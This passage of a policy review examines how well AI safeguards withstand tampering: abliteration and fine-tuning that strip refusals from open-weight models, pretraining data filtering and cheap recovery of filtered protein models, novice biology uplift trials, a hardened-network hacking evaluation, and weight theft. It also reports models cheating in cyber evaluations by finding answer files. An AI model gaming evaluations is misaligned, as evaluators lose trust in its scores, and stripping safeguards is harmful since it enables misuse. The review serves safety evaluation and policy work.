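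TAR held up better, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The table gives the abliteration success rates reported in different parts of the paper.

| Test | Main comparison | Comparison by number of attempts | Comparison with a different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26% | 26% | 83% |
| AdvBench | 62% | 68% | Not reported |
| HarmBench | 33% | 77% | Not reported |

The 83% comes from another automatic judge and different test requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 26%. Kuo and colleagues don't explain the other two discrepancies. Abliteration clearly weakened TAR's protection on at least two of the three tests, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

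These rates also measure a persistent attacker's success. The researchers tried 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any version worked. With one version chosen at random, the rate on BeaverTails was 4% for SEAM and 5% for TAR. With one version chosen in advance on a separate set of requests, it was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. On this test, a single well-chosen edit defeats most of SEAM's protection, while an attacker on TAR has to keep trying different versions.

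SEAM also did badly against fine-tuning in this study. When Kuo and colleagues trained on a mixture of 10% harmful and 90% harmless examples, attacks succeeded 73.4% of the time against SEAM and 76.6% against the undefended model. In an earlier test by Wang and colleagues that also mixed harmful and harmless examples, SEAM kept the harmfulness score below 10% even when a fifth of the examples were harmful. The studies used different models and judges. Unlike Kuo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also trained SEAM on examples from the same collection that they used in the attack. A defence that works only against examples like its training data would be little use against an attacker who uses different ones.

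Kuo and colleagues tested only whether these models would refuse. TAR's main purpose is to block hazardous knowledge, and abliteration may have less effect on a model that has lost the knowledge or can no longer express it. But the paper still gives evaluators good reason to start with attacks that need few resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that someone who runs a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than training it would take.

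Defenders can add abliteration to the attacks they rehearse in training. When Kuo and colleagues did this with the undefended Llama model, abliteration's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning worked as well as before. Combining this training with TAR reduced the rates to 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Both rates are still far too high for a safeguard against serious harm.

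### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can remove the relevant texts before pretraining instead of training a model to hide what it learned from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), including several researchers from AISI, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A more lenient version, used only in the last phase of training, sent flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

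The filtered models kept their general abilities but did no better than chance on biology questions that they had to answer without seeing a list of options. The researchers then fine-tuned them on scientific papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those other defences but had no effect on the filtered models, as an evaluator would expect if the knowledge were missing.

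However, a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about published papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. An attacker could supply such passages through a search tool, so an evaluator should test a filtered model with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when hazardous subjects come up, stopped the filtered models from using the passages. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

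Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of behaviour. In further experiments, models pretrained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn harmful than ordinary models. The researchers suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything.

The study tested only one size of model, which was text-only and had no training as an assistant. Even the unfiltered version got only about half of the WMDP biology questions right, so the experiment could not show how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Based on the cost of making WMDP,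 they estimate that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Restoring a protein model for $80

Protein models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as language models learn from text. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and some leave data on viruses out of training as a precaution. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model with up to 40 billion weights, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to limit. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the experiment cannot show how much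 of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, made that comparison by training protein models of five sizes, up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins and, in the larger models, at predicting the effects of mutations. It hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on those proteins as they got larger.

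The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, and checked at intervals whether each had caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computing each model needed to catch up fully at predicting missing parts of viral proteins. The cost for the largest model comes from the study, and the other two are calculated at the same price per operation.

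| Weights | Computing for full recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | About $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | About $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Recovering the ability to predict mutations took less computing. Fine-tuning slightly worsened the models' performance on non-viral proteins, but the loss was at most about a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

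If the cost rose in proportion to model size, restoring a protein model with 40 billion weights would cost about $600–1,100. This is a rough guess, because the study trained only one model of each kind and tested one design. The cost could also be lower, because the researchers tried only one form of attack. They note that their tests measure how well a model predicts proteins and do not show whether it could help anyone cause harm.

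### Why the two results differ

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering highly tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues say it does not last against modest resources. They disagree largely because they judge it by different standards. Fine-tuning a language model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs by the 6*ND* rule, slightly less than the 14–24 that restored the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50, while the Effective Altruism Forum post puts it at about $200. That is a lot of fine-tuning compared with the few dozen steps that defeat some safeguards, but almost any attacker could afford it.

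The studies also describe the endpoint of the language model attack differently. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted 10,000 steps of training, while Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance. Nobody has published a full curve that runs until the filtered model matches the unfiltered one, which would show how many steps complete recovery takes. For now, $50 is the price of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and complete recovery may have a different price.

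The attackers' data probably mattered more than the difference in size. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the sequences that the filter had removed, most of which are in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues trained twice on about 24,000 papers. If the discarded documents were of average length, the strict filter removed around 42 billion tokens from the main training set, well over 100 times as much as the attack used. Many of those documents were harmless, but an attacker with a larger and better-chosen part of them might have recovered more.

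The kind of knowledge may also affect how quickly a filtered model can be retrained. A protein model learns patterns that many related sequences share, so each new sequence helps with others. Scientific facts are often independent, and a paper about one virus may not help a model answer a question about another. This would make a filtered language model slower to retrain than a protein model, but neither study tested the explanation directly.

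An evaluator can separate the effect of data from the effect of computing power by running the same attack twice, first with only the material that the assumed attacker could find, and then with the documents that the filter removed. The developer should still have those documents and could supply them under secure conditions. If the model recovers quickly with them and slowly without them, the safeguard's strength depends on how hard they are to get. Text already on the public web may be easy to get, in which case a government would gain little from the filter. If the data is unpublished or restricted, controlling access to it could protect the model better than anything the developer does to the weights.

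## How far the results predict real misuse

A fine-tuning test usually ends with a score on a proxy benchmark, a harmless or less harmful test that stands in for the dangerous task. For the measured ability to lead to harm, the model has to do as well on the real task as on the proxy, and someone who wants to cause harm has to get that performance out of it, make an attempt, and get past the defences. Researchers have studied some of these steps much more thoroughly than others.

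### From a score to harm

A simple formula combines the steps:

expected successful attacks = attempts × chance of completing the technical work × chance of getting past the defences.

A capability test provides evidence about the technical work, and usually about only part of it. Suppose a project has five stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that made success certain at one stage would double that to about 6%. A model that raised the chance at every stage to 60% would increase it to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. An evaluator who tested a single stage could easily rank these two models in the wrong order.

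Hacking tests resemble the real task fairly closely. A practice network can run the same software as a company's network, and an agent can attack either without a person carrying out the steps. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These accidents are direct evidence that skills measured in practice environments also work outside them. Biology tests resemble the real task less closely, because a person has to carry out the model's suggestions in a laboratory.

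Capability tests provide almost no evidence about how many times people will attempt misuse. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Greater efficiency could still lead people who already want to attack to make more attempts. Biological attacks are so rare that past cases give hardly any basis for estimating how many more people would try with a better model.

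### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift by comparing novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used questions and programming tasks done on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was a randomised trial in a laboratory. The models were of the same generation, so together the studies give a rough idea of how much of the help seen on computer tasks is lost in laboratory work.

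| | Computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Assignment | 47 at random; 10 alternated between conditions | All at random |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main models | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series; Gemini 2.5; Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; GPT-5 for the last two weeks |
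| Main result | 4.16 times more accurate with models | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 2.63–6.87 | 0.24–2.62 |

On the computer tasks, novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

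The figure of 4.16 probably overstates how much the scores rose. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold rise on one test as the most extreme case, and the average rise should not exceed that. The 4.16 may be a ratio of odds. If accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, for example, the odds of a right answer rise fourfold, but the score rises only two and a half times.

Hong and colleagues had participants work alone, without written procedures, on tasks based on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and turned off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. On the main measure, four of the 77 people who could use models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not.

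So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74–2.62. The interval is compatible with no benefit, but it makes a fourfold increase unlikely.

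There were also signs that the models helped people make partial progress. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models did so about six days sooner. That group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success.

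In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, against 12% of those without. Both predictions were much higher than the trial's results. The predicted ratio of about 2.3 is just inside the trial's wide interval, so the specialists may not have been badly wrong about the relative benefit. But an official who used benchmark scores to estimate how many novices would be capable would probably have overestimated the number too.

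Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or did not know what to ask next. Models often gave incorrect genetic sequences, and people who used them more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better than text. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem on the computer tasks: models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

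Earlier evidence comes from much smaller studies, some with as few as 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, Claude models gave notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But planning is done on a screen, where models seem to help most.

Neither of the 2026 studies used a model fine-tuned for the dangerous task. The laboratory trial is still relevant because its participants could use o3, which did about as well in biology as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If similar benchmark scores mean similar help to novices, that version of gpt-oss would also have given them a modest amount of help in 2025. The comparison is loose because turning off a model's classifier does not remove its trained refusals. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result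 as a worst-case estimate.

Their trial also left out work that a real attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. This made success easier, so the completion rates, though low, are if anything higher than novices would achieve in a real attempt.

### Hacking a hardened network

The strongest recent evidence about hacking comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as AISI's hardest network yet. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no route deliberately built in for the model to find.

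The models began with access to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of its research systems. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, and gave the models this goal but no further help. The table shows the results, with medians reported by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
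| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Even so, the change since gpt-oss is large. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

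A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network once inside it than that they can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.

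More importantly, although the network ran automated security software, no person or AI investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. The test therefore shows little about whether a model could stay undetected for 15 hours in a company with a competent security team.

These models may have improved least at avoiding detection, a skill that tests without active defenders leave out. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks, and from 51% to 52% for evasion.

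Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that the same model compromised a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations may have defined "hardened" differently or given the model different tools or amounts of time, and AISI's setup error helped the model. A government that had seen only one of these assessments might have reached a very different conclusion about the model from one that had seen only the other.

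Cheating is another reason for caution about hacking scores. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats by finding the answer file has shown some ability, but not necessarily the one the evaluator wanted to measure. If nobody reads the transcripts, the score will overstate what the model could do to a target that has no answer file.

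### More computing, better tools and coding agents

Other features of testing make models look weaker than an attacker would find them. Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work on a task. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI found that raising this limit changes a model's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast frontier models appear to be improving.

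The Zero Energy results show how large the effect can be. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, the score would have fallen from 100% to roughly 50% with no change in the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more tokens or different prompts.

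Longer runs can also raise the original model's score and make the contribution of fine-tuning look smaller. The evaluator can separate the effect of run length from that of fine-tuning by testing both models with several limits on run length, up to the longest run the assumed attacker could afford.

Attackers can also improve the software around a model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, because the real threat is a complete system of model, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and has a commercial interest in alarming conclusions, but it agrees with AISI on this point. AISI thinks better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all improve on its Zero Energy results.

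Attackers can also combine models. Zhang and colleagues let participants compare answers from several models, and cite research on attackers who use combinations of models to get around the safeguards of each. An attacker might use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed only for the requests that a stronger closed model refuses. Evaluating either model alone would miss what the attacker could do with both.

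Coding agents may matter most for the attacker budget, because they let attackers use money in place of expertise. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) describes a small test with Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to retrain the model on the excluded kind of data. The work took one weekend in March 2026 and cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

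The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. Since DNA has four letters, random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On the viral sequences used for training, the median fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On similar sequences left out of training, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but this smaller drop could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The researchers stopped training while the model was still improving, so a longer run might have given a clearer result.

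Black, an expert, had earlier taken several weeks to do similar work, but the comparison with Lukosiute's weekend is not quite fair, because other researchers had since published code for fine-tuning Evo 2 and Lukosiute already knew how to work with AI systems. The authors consider the added danger low, because other public models are already better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse. The case still weakens any estimate that treats a lack of biological training as a serious obstacle to retraining a model.

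Lack of data may remain an obstacle even after expertise becomes easy to get. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The public database it learned from cost about $12 billion to build over decades. Even an agent that can write training code in an afternoon cannot supply data from thousands of laboratory experiments that nobody has run.

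In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. The tests are relevant to managed access, in which a developer keeps a tool's weights private and vets its users. If an agent can recreate the tool from a paper, an attacker doesn't need to steal or download the weights. A test of how well the original tool resists tampering will then underestimate the capabilities that attacker can get.

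### What attackers have done so far

Models stripped of their refusals are easy to find. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss alone. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the original gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. These counts measure availability better than misuse, since many people remove refusals out of curiosity or because refusals interfere with legitimate work.

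The clearest documented harm from altered open-weight models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making it, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. The model's output is itself the harmful material, so the user needs no laboratory and does not have to defeat anyone's defences. Biological misuse takes many more steps, so it may not spread as easily.

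There is now evidence that criminals routinely use AI for hacking. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It linked the rise to software that directs AI agents through an attack, combined with cheap open models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups both use one such program, Artex. Attackers reportedly used it in October to compromise the European Commission.

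Earlier warnings had been more tentative. Three weeks before, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both observations can be true because the NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, so they could increase without much use of the new flaws.

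The NCSC says the agents also gave attackers speed beyond that of people, exhaustive searching and low running costs at scale, which a capability score does not measure well. It adds that the agents currently make enough noise to be easy to detect. Fine-tuning tests measure the hardest task a model can do, but much of the recent harm seems to come from easy tasks that agents can now repeat very cheaply. Evaluators would therefore learn more about criminal use by also reporting the cost of each success.

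States have also used AI agents. Booz Allen cites Anthropic's late 2025 report of a large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Anthropic's closed Claude models, so they did not need weights or fine-tuning. Booz Allen also cites reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026.

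There is less evidence that attackers fine-tune models for dangerous tasks. Casper and colleagues cite open-weight variants, discovered in 2025, that someone had trained specifically for malicious tasks. But none of these reports describes an attacker who trained a model to improve its skill at biology or advanced hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then used it. Ready-made stripped models and illegally resold access may be good enough for most criminals. A score that includes a million dollars of extra training overstates the danger these criminals currently pose. However, private fine-tuning leaves few traces, and a capable group would have good reason to hide it.

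### Stolen weights

Model weights can leak without a break-in. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week they appeared on a public forum. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Thefts by states would be harder to document, since the thief would have reason to stay quiet and the company might never notice. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

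Developers treat theft as a serious threat. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI added protections when it introduced GPT-6 Astra, including stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The label applies to a model that can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

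AISI takes its Zero Energy results as support for the Critical rating. The results also give a first estimate of what a thief could do with the Astra models, since a thief would not face OpenAI's safeguards either. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days in mid-November and used a version that OpenAI had not yet released. This is consistent with OpenAI supplying a version with reduced safeguards. It is unclear whether AISI had the weights, but it did not need them for this test.

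Fine-tuning could not have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy, because the model solved every run. It might still have made the model faster, cheaper or harder to detect, or better at attacking a network with active defenders. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could have changed much more, because a model that fails every attempt may be far below the necessary level or one short training run away from it. An evaluator who cannot train the model has trouble telling which.

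AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", and the description fits well when someone has stolen the weights. Four days of testing could not cover what a state might do with the same weights in a year. The state could run thousands of copies of the model, train the model on records of the state's own past operations and connect it to tools that no evaluator has, all without the developer seeing any requests.

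Someone who stole a very large model would still need many expensive processors to run it, and software that divides the work among them efficiently. The thief would not get the developer's engineers, training data or later improvements, and within months the stolen model might be no better than the best open-weight ones. A state could probably get the hardware, but a criminal group that had bribed an employee for the model might struggle to use it.

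AISI's measured costs also need adjusting for a thief who runs the model privately. The median of $168 per success is the estimated cost of using the model and excludes the expense of setting up private computers to run it. For a handful of attacks, renting access through a stolen account or an illegal reseller would be far cheaper than that setup, but the attacker would face OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI tightened those safeguards for the public release while offering a more permissive version to vetted security users.

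### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing models and tools make possible, while absolute risk is the total. OpenAI relied largely on an argument about marginal risk when it released gpt-oss, comparing the fine-tuned model with open-weight models that anyone could already download.

One strength of the argument is that if an attacker can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one protects nobody and forfeits its benefits. Comparing two models on the same tests is also much easier than estimating how many people either would help to cause harm. The tests' errors partly cancel out, because a test that exaggerates practical ability probably exaggerates it for both models.

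Petropoulos and colleagues object that existing models are "a moving target" as a baseline. Suppose a government accepts releases that increase expected harm by up to 5% over the models already available, and each new release increases it by 5%. After 15 releases, expected harm is 1.05¹⁵, or about 2.1 times its original level, although every release passed. Developers can also benefit from a competitor's carelessness, because once one publishes a dangerous model without testing it, all the others can point out that theirs adds no further harm. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed gpt-oss within weeks with models of similar capability and presented no comparable evaluations.

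A fixed baseline solves the problem of accumulation. The uplift studies use one, since they compare people who have AI models with people who have only the internet. Their results therefore measure something different from OpenAI's. A new model could give novices substantial uplift over the internet and still add no marginal risk, if last year's models gave them just as much. An official who sees only one of these findings may think the model is far safer or far more dangerous than they would if they saw both.

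The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. A single developer cannot recall its competitors' models, so it can reasonably ask what its own release would add. A government that can set rules for every developer in its jurisdiction has more influence over which models become available, so it should also ask whether all the releases together are acceptable. But it cannot withdraw models already in circulation and may have no authority over foreign developers.

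Absolute risk can change while models stay the same. AI is speeding up the search for software flaws. Software companies are now fixing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux project patched more than a thousand in one month. A model that could break into most networks in June may be able to break into fewer by December. In biology, Righetti and colleagues recommend mandatory screening of DNA orders, which would make every attacker less likely to succeed, whatever model they used. Governments should therefore review their thresholds as defences change.

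### Predictions for novices, skilled groups and states

It is well established that refusals in an open-weight model provide little protection against novices. Copies with the refusals removed are free to download, and most participants in the computer study easily got what they needed even from models with safeguards. There is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices only modest help in a laboratory. A model's high score on a written biology test, before or after fine-tuning, is a poor predictor of what a beginner can do with cells and equipment. But it would be wrong to apply the 2025 result to the much stronger models of late 2026, which no comparable trial has tested. Better guidance through images or video could remove some of the obstacles participants faced.

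Hacking tests predict real misuse by skilled groups fairly well when the target has familiar weaknesses and nobody is watching closely. The NCSC's reports of faster and cheaper attacks are consistent with the test results. Predictions for well-defended organisations are much less reliable, because the tests leave out human responders and the evidence on evasion is weaker. In biology, the Evo 2 case shows that a technically able person can retrain a specialised model without knowing the subject. Neither uplift study tested whether such a model would help a trained biologist cause harm. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers, so their own results for novices may underestimate what skilled people could do.

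For states, the results best support a prediction of the minimum they could do. A state that stole GPT-6.2 Astra and could run it should be able to repeat what AISI saw on Zero Energy against similar networks, if it already had a foothold inside and faced no active defenders. There is no published basis for estimating how much more it could do after a year of secret training. In biology, even the minimum is uncertain, because a state weapons programme already has experts and laboratories, and a test of knowledge or troubleshooting cannot measure how much a model would add to them.
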